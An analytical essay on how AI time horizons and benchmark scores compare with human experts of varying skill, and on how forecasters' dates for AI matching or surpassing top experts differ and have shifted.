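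The pay also encouraged people to give up. According to Witkin, they earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for each task they completed. The bonus was half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. Someone on $100 an hour would get an extra $200 for completing a task with an average time of four hours. A person who had worked for an hour and seemed likely to fail could therefore earn more by moving to an easier task.

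Witkin thinks the pay also encouraged people to work slowly. The fastest person on each task got a second, larger bonus, but someone who was sure to succeed and didn't expect to be the fastest could earn another $100 by taking an extra hour. This effect is plausible, and so is the effect of giving struggling people a reason to quit, so the payment scheme may have made people look both slower and less reliable than they were.

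### Newcomers and maintainers

METR used a few changes needed in its own software to test the effect of familiarity with the code. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR then scored each contractor's work, with a score of 1 meaning that the maintainers could use it unchanged.

| Change | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Extra time | Contractor's score |
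|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| B | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| C (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| D | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

The extra time was fairly similar across the four changes, which suggests that most of it went into getting to know the project. If getting to know a project always took 80 minutes, a contractor would need 17 times as long as a maintainer for a five-minute job but only 17% longer for an eight-hour job. The real gap on long jobs is probably larger, because they usually require learning more about the project. Four comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

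METR found something similar when its contractors tried six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Other engineers had estimated how long each task would take someone with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on the other two, which were estimated at one to four hours.

AI agents seemed to struggle as much as the contractors, though for different reasons. Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on changes to METR's software. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. Change D, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes, but the agents failed at it about 30 times in a row. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the agents did but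 struggled with the wider context of the code.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at learning an unfamiliar project. But METR still describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, so a long time horizon doesn't show that AI can match someone who has worked on the same code for years.

### From the typical person to the fastest of 100

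The times METR recorded are roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose the times of experts follow this pattern too, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms. The fastest of 100 people is typically about 2.51 standard deviations faster than the median, or faster by a factor of

e^(0.7 × 2.51) ≈ 5.8

A task that takes the median expert eight hours would take this person about 1 hour 23 minutes. If they are 5.8 times as fast on every task, every AI horizon measured in their time shrinks by a factor of 5.8. METR's March 2026 estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would become about two hours.

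A factor of 5.8 is about 2.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach any given horizon about 10 months later when measured against the fastest of 100 experts than against the median expert.

The 0.7 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed standard deviation | Fastest of 100 | Delay | Fastest of 10,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 times as fast | 6 months | 4.7 times as fast | 9 months |
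| 0.7 | 5.8 times as fast | 10 months | 15 times as fast | 16 months |
| 1.0 | 12 times as fast | 14 months | 47 times as fast | 22 months |

METR's data provide a rough check. METR says that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would make its task lengths about 25% longer. If times are lognormal and their logarithms have standard deviation s, the ordinary average is e^(s²/2) times the geometric mean, so a 25% difference implies that s is about 0.67. Because only a few people did each task, this calculation probably underestimates the spread in people's times. But some of that spread is luck, since the same person's time can vary from day to day.

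A 1960s study by Sackman and colleagues found that some programmers were up to ten times as fast as others. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) points out that the study had only 12 programmers and based its conclusion on the extremes. A tenfold gap between the fastest and slowest of 12 people is about what one would expect if the natural log of speed had a standard deviation of 0.7.

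*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) finds that scientists' productivity differs by about the same amount. Workers seem to differ less in most other occupations that economists have studied, where those at the 90th percentile are typically about 1.5 to 5 times as productive as those at the 10th. If productivity is lognormal, these ratios correspond to standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.63. A standard deviation of 0.7 is therefore plausible for programming and research but probably too high for simpler work.

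The calculation also assumes that the same person is the fastest on every task. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* cites a 2019 analysis by Nichols, which found that a developer who is productive on one task isn't necessarily productive on another. If only half of the variance in people's times came from lasting differences in skill, the most skilled of 100 people would be about 3.5 times as fast as the median, and the delay would be about seven months.

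Slow people aren't always less skilled. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), most of the 72 recorded times for one programming task were under five hours, but an advanced Java developer who worked as if for a paying client took about 13 hours. Some of the spread in people's times therefore comes from how thorough they chose to be.

A speed multiple also leaves out top experts' ability to solve problems that most of their colleagues never could, as Andrew Wiles did when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

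### Does the choice of people change the trend?

A constant speed advantage for top experts would delay AI's progress against them without changing its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this using o1's horizon of 39 minutes and an older doubling time of 218 days. Halving the horizon would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about seven months, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

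The growth rate would change if the experts' advantage depended on task length. Witkin suspects that specialists have a larger advantage on long tasks, because nobody can do very short tasks much faster. Suppose specialists are no faster than METR's people on 10-minute tasks but ten times as fast on 10-hour tasks. When AI's horizon grows from 10 minutes to 10 hours by METR's measure, it would grow only from 10 minutes to 1 hour in specialists' time. A doubling time of four months would become about nine months.

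Familiarity with a project may have the opposite effect, because it saves a larger share of the time on short tasks. AI's horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, where the task lengths assume some familiarity with the code, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think low time estimates for easy SWE-bench tasks explain some of the difference, by making weaker models' horizons look too short and so exaggerating later progress.

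METR found that adding random errors to its task lengths barely changed the trend, which partly answers Witkin's complaint about small samples. But the test doesn't rule out an advantage that grows with task length, which wouldn't cancel out as random errors mostly do. METR also acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no measured human times, so it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

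### Dates for different levels of skill

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026) estimates when AI reaches several levels of human skill. It uses a statistical method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, even if nobody has tested all the models on the same benchmarks. The lab added groups of people to this scale as if they were AI models, using human scores from published studies.

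| Group | Capability score | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people, mostly paid online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists, educated in other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts, such as specialists with PhDs | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from extending a straight line through the scores of the leading AI models, which rose by about one point every 14 or 15 months. The lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for when AI will match the top performers.

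That interval leaves out the uncertainty about how good the top performers are, which is probably the largest source of error. Their capability score is based on two results. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, and the best player scored 90% on GeoBench, a geography benchmark. A one-point error in that capability score would move the projected date by more than a year.

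The data for the other groups are also limited. Two groups of experts scored 81% and 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, though both consisted of people with or pursuing PhDs, or at a similar level. When the lab included eight benchmarks it had removed for being easy for people but hard for AI, average people ranked above domain experts. Average people had taken most of the easy tests, while experts had mainly taken the hard ones.

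The October 2027 date is therefore only a rough guess. It also refers to AI matching top performers on well-defined technical questions, and the lab warns that this wouldn't mean AI could replace them at work.

### Teams and records

A committee should usually be harder to beat than any one of its members. On the lab's scale, committees score 0.43 points higher than individual domain experts, a gap equal to only about six months of AI progress.

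METR's data suggest that the gain from extra people could be much larger. Its fitted curve gives one person about a 20.6% chance of completing a 19-hour task. If three people tried it separately and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.794³ ≈ 50%

The three people would have a 50% horizon of about 19 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for one person. As with an agent's repeated attempts, the real gain would be smaller if everyone fails the same tasks or nobody can recognise a correct solution. Still, a company can give a task to the employee best suited to it, or pass it to another if the first gets stuck, so METR's figure for individual contractors probably understates what a company's staff can do.

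AI systems can also work in teams, so a fair comparison would allow teams on both sides, as FutureEval did when it compared ten professional forecasters with ten bots.

The best past human result is often an even harder target, because it can be the product of years of work by many people. METR's NanoGPT agents, for example, had to improve on a record that contestants had been lowering for nearly two years. An AI that failed to beat the record might still beat any one of those contestants in a new contest.

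But an AI trying to beat a past record can study it, borrow its ideas and make hundreds of attempts, while the record stays fixed. Beating a record therefore shows that the AI has produced something new, but not that it would beat the record holder if both had the same starting point and another week.

Kwa and colleagues tried a milder version of this comparison by using the fastest successful time on each task instead of the average. They report that this and similar checks left their results largely unchanged. But the fastest of three people would typically be only about 1.8 times as fast as the median if the standard deviation is 0.7, so the check doesn't show what would happen with the fastest of 100.

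### Experts who use AI

Top experts can now use AI, so a comparison that excludes it is less realistic. METR has handled this inconsistently. On most of its longer tasks, it threw out attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed AI tools on the RE-Bench research tasks.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should more often test people and AI working together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* to the usual focus on whether AI alone can outperform people.

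If AI is compared with an expert who uses the same AI, the expert can always get a draw by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. If only quality counts, the AI can't win more often than it loses unless the expert makes its answers worse. It could therefore never become a heavy favourite over a sensible expert, even one who contributed nothing.

It is more useful to ask how much the expert adds to what the AI can do alone. Suppose an AI solves 60% of problems, and an expert solves half of all the problems, including half of those the AI misses. If the expert can always recognise a correct answer, together they solve 80%, so the expert adds 20 percentage points. If the AI improves to 96%, they solve 98% together, and the expert adds only two points. The expert's time might then cost more than those two points are worth.

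### Better human baselines

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites a 2025 paper in which Wei and colleagues concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for reliable comparisons between people and AI. The lab recommends the paper's checklist as a standard for describing how researchers tested people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out similar requirements for reports on AI's chemical and biological abilities. Developers who compare an AI with people should state how they recruited participants, how many took part and what qualifications they had. They should also report the participants' scores, the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide another point of comparison.

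Without such details, even a high win rate is hard to interpret, as with Claude Opus 5.5's 86 wins out of 100 in the scientific coding test.

Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Such a sample makes sense for deciding whether AI has reached a general human level, but it is nearly useless for comparing AI with top experts. If one adult in 10,000 specialises in a field, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no specialists.

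*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) suggests comparing AI with the whole range of human performance instead of a single "average" or "expert" score. Readers could then see whether an AI beats half of people or all but one in 10,000. But a test of 100 people can't directly measure how well the best person in 10,000 performs. Researchers would have to recruit the best people deliberately or extrapolate from the sample, and the extrapolation is very uncertain. With the standard deviations considered earlier, the fastest person in 10,000 could be from about 5 to 47 times as fast as the median.

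## When do forecasters expect AI to pass the best experts?

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, AI will pass the fastest of 10,000 experts a year or two after it passes a typical one. Forecasters' dates for AI matching or passing human workers vary by far more, from the end of 2027 to the end of the century, and differences in wording explain only part of that gap.

### Extending the trend

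The simplest method is to extend METR's curve. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest measured horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, uses 4 months for one forecaster and 4.5 for another. In January 2026, METR fitted a curve to models released since 2024 and got a doubling time of 89 days.

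METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon from there takes

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 |
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |

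The starting point matters nearly as much as the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for this model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the low end gives a date of August 2027 and the high end gives September 2026, which has already passed. METR's old tasks are too short to show whether AI has reached that point.

Even the slowest projection in the table is about two years earlier than METR's original one. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's first time-horizon paper, still stood by its long-run trend, which reaches a time horizon of one month in 2030. The leading models of 2026 are well above that trend.

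Reaching a one-month horizon would not amount to beating the best experts. It would mean that AI has an even chance of completing self-contained tasks that take a month for skilled people who are new to the project. Writing for METR, Kwa adds that some work isn't worth handing to AI until it succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also doubts that doubling the horizon halves the human work that remains. An agent might need human help half as often, but it would probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure would take longer to fix.

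The delays from two of these gaps can be roughly estimated. The 80% horizons of recent models have been between a quarter and a tenth of their 50% horizons, so the 80% horizon should reach one month 2 to 3.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does. If a top expert is 5.8 times as fast as the people METR timed, measuring in the expert's time adds another 2.5 doublings. AI's 80% horizon would then reach one month of a top expert's work between about November 2028 and April 2029 with a four-month doubling time, or between late 2030 and the summer of 2031 with a seven-month doubling time. These dates don't account for how often the expert would succeed at the same tasks, so they don't show when AI would outperform the expert.

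Very long time horizons may also become less meaningful. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suspects on her blog Planned Obsolescence that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size.

Cotra doubts that splitting up large projects would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. She also thinks that proving a hard mathematical conjecture may not be divisible in this way. Top experts probably do more work that is hard to divide than most people do, so AI could take over large software projects well before it beats those experts at everything.

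### From coding speed to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model. It first predicts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power.

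Originally, each forecaster guessed the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and METR's trend determined how much effective compute that would take. These guesses can change quickly. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess for the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

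The forecast is even more sensitive to whether doubling times will keep shrinking. This assumption is disputed, and changing it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa's simpler alternative, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters instead of 33. He accepts that a complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand.

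The AI Futures Project agreed that relying on time horizons had serious weaknesses. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. The group's favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

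u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The time needed is therefore

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The inputs are uncertain, but they affect the date much less than the disputed parameter does. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2, the formula gives May 2029. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the group estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from these surveys, which would bring Kokotajlo's date forward to November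 2027. But the surveys measure what employees believe about their own productivity, and people often misjudge this.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

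All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for the full one.

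### From an automated coder to top experts

An Automated Coder could be worse than top experts at nearly everything except programming. The AI Futures model simulates AI speeding up its own development to forecast the progress from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An important input to the model is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Lifland's median estimate is that top taste is worth about four times as much as a typical researcher's. The faster AI improves from typical to top taste, the earlier the model's date for TED-AI. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero Research, which ran the test, hadn't published it by August, so outsiders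 couldn't tell how good those experts were.

Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output using their own judgement. Halstead, for instance, thought the model's estimates for an Automated Coder were overconfident. He lowered the probability of one by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also made their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. In August, a commenter on the update noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029. Lifland's was around January 2035 at the start of the year, so the April change would put it around mid-2033.

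These figures may already be out of date. The group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, a milestone that comes after the Automated Coder in the group's model. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so TED-AI could arrive later than forecast.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI are more than four years apart, although they use the same definition and model. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the biggest difference outside the model is their intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. Kokotajlo also expects AI's research taste to improve faster.

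TED-AI is a very demanding milestone. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* gave it an even chance of arriving by July 2029. A reader asked whether that meant AI could design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer, and the reply was yes. In 2026, even the best agents in *OSWorld 2.0* built a metal bracket with the wrong dimensions, so meeting that date would require very fast progress at a kind of work where AI has been weak.

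Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects TED-AI later than Kokotajlo does. He intends TED-AI to include beating the top human expert in every reasonably important field of research, apart from physical work. In spring 2026, he gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave a 26% chance of full automation by then, meaning that losing the humans would slow research by only about 5%. His median was early 2031 for the easier of these milestones and 2034 for TED-AI.

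Greenblatt expects getting from automated research to TED-AI to typically take less than three and a half years, though. If automated research arrives before 2035, his median for the gap is only about 1.75 years. Redwood Research explains that the medians for each stage don't add up to the median for the whole process when each stage has some chance of taking very long. Suppose two stages each have a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 10, independently of each other. The median for each stage is 2 years, but there is only a 36% chance that both are quick, so the median total is 12 years. A forecaster can therefore have a late median for TED-AI and still expect a fast transition once AI can do its own research.

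People at AI companies tend to give earlier dates. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, over twice Greenblatt's probability for a similar milestone. In November, Tao Lin, who works on safety at Anthropic, predicted that AI would match or surpass the world's top experts in almost every field, including film-making, by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (IT之家, 2026). His is one of the few predictions about the world's top experts specifically. He gave no probability, and he thought mass unemployment in 2027 extremely unlikely because replacing physical work would need far more robots.

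Headlines can make experts' forecasts sound firmer than they are. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say superintelligence "may arrive" as soon as 2027, but an expert who gave that only a 5% chance could say the same.

### Surveys and prediction platforms

Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, the median arrival date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

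Together, the experts' two medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), with the chance reaching 50% some time later. This estimate is approximate because the two medians may come from different panelists. Still, quoting 2050 without the condition that AI reaches this level before 2100 makes the panel sound more optimistic than it was.

AI Impacts ran an earlier, larger survey. It invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098. The sample came from people who had published at leading conferences and in one journal. AI companies now publish less, so their staff were probably underrepresented, and including more of them might have made the dates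 earlier.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The easier milestone requires one system to pass tests such as seeming human in conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one also requires assembling a model car. Neither requires AI to beat the best experts at anything, so AI could reach both milestones and still be worse than top experts. It could also beat them at all desk work but miss the harder milestone because it can't assemble the car.

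### How much the question explains

| Forecast | Comparator | Tasks | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Top experts, matched | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Before about February 2029, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Top experts, matched | Virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Top experts, beaten in research | Remote work and all important research | 2034 |
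| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | "Human workers" | Every task, physical ones included | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | "Human workers" | Every occupation | 2098 |
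| Metaculus, July 2026 | Fixed tests, mostly at ordinary human level | A few tests, including a model car | October 2032 |

The definitions explain little of the gap between the first three rows and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's dates are 13 to more than 20 years later, even though its question compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, who is easier to beat than a top expert. The question is stricter about cost and about covering every mainly non-physical occupation, and it concerns when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. These conditions could plausibly add several years, since AI might lag badly in one or two occupations, but they are unlikely to add two decades if AI matches top experts at virtually everything by 2029.

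Most of that gap is therefore probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt expect AI to speed up its own development. If many panelists expect little or no speedup, they would give much later dates even for the same milestone.

Wording matters much more in AI Impacts' survey, where it accounts for the 56 years between the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations. Including physical tasks probably makes both dates later.

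Jacob Hilton's forecast shows how people could agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether that counts as "most tasks." In 2025, he thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse than people at most office jobs. He considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, even if AI didn't speed up its own development. About a year later, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

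In Hilton's scenario, AI would be a heavy favourite to outperform the best mathematicians years before it met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. First Proof's October results, in which one system solved nine of ten research problems, are consistent with the mathematics part of this scenario, but they don't show how long office work would lag behind mathematics.

None of these forecasts gives a date for AI having a 90% chance of beating top experts. The TED-AI forecasts come closest, but AI that strong would presumably arrive later than TED-AI, perhaps soon afterwards if AI was speeding up its own research by then.

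### Reasons to expect slower progress

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He argues that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, and that neither can keep growing so quickly. During reinforcement learning, a model may write for hours and get only a pass or a fail at the end, so it learns little for the computing power it uses. Longer reasoning makes every task more expensive, which limits how much reasoning customers will pay for.

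The point about cost is disputed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff whose title says that AI's improvements "haven’t come from it getting less affordable". METR's time horizons also showed no slowdown up to Claude Opus 4.6. But Ord's argument is mainly about 2027 onward, so results from early 2026 can't refute it.

Greenblatt thinks growth in computing power will start to slow within about three years, because factories won't be able to make chips fast enough or investors won't keep spending more. He saw early signs of this in shortages of memory chips. The expected slowdown is one reason someone can predict very fast progress in 2026 and still have a median forecast in the 2030s.

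A slowdown in AI progress would delay later milestones much more than earlier ones. If progress ran at half speed from the start of 2028, a milestone due in February 2029 would slip by about a year, to spring 2030, and one due in mid-2033 by five and a half years, to the start of 2039. If Kokotajlo is right that TED-AI is close, it may arrive before a slowdown could delay it much.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

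Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months typically took six to 18. Todd's own predictions for the end of 2026, which critics had dismissed as company hype, were also too slow.

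If the same rule applied to Tao Lin's prediction, AI would match top experts in almost every field between the end of 2027 and early 2030. Applying the rule this way is a large extrapolation, since it comes from short-term predictions that people could check.

Todd's results are a good reason to give less weight to the late dates from surveys, but they don't show that those dates are wrong. AI has improved faster on benchmarks than in most jobs, so a superforecaster could have underestimated benchmark scores and still be right that automating every office occupation will take decades.

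Cotra's forecasts went out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra raised her year-end estimate to more than 100 hours.

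METR's old tasks can't show whether her revised forecast was right. If the horizon was 16 hours in March and doubled every four months, it would be about 76 hours by December. With METR's 89-day doubling time, it would be about 136 hours. Her original median was too low on either assumption, but her revised one is at least in the right range.

She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. OpenAI estimated in October that AI succeeded at only 35% of the company's research tasks that take people four to eight hours, so this almost certainly won't happen. That doesn't count against her forecast, since she thought there was a 90% chance it wouldn't.

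The AI Futures Project has graded its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. By August 2026, events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which made it closer than most forecasts. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group did the grading itself and dropped some older predictions from the calculation. The scenario also got some things clearly wrong. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public cared about AI.

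Individual forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then to about 2033. Greenblatt also moved towards later dates in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then roughly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from 15% to nearly 30%. Changes this large within a year suggest that a difference of two or three years between medians means very little.

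In each of AI Impacts' surveys, researchers have given an earlier date for machines doing every task: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters are using their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict whether their next date will be earlier or later. Four surveys are too few to prove a bias, but researchers will probably give an earlier date again in the next one, because the 2024 answers predate all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

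Metaculus is a partial exception. In December 2025, its median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027, according to jdinkla, a personal list of AI forecasts. By July 2026, the forecast date was ten months later, despite a year of rapid progress. The milestone depends on a few specific tests, and companies may see little reason to run them.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects this to be clearly disproved by the middle of that year. He predicts that in early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that take an AI company's research engineer a full day, if the engineer is new to the task. OpenAI's 35% success rate in October was still short of that.
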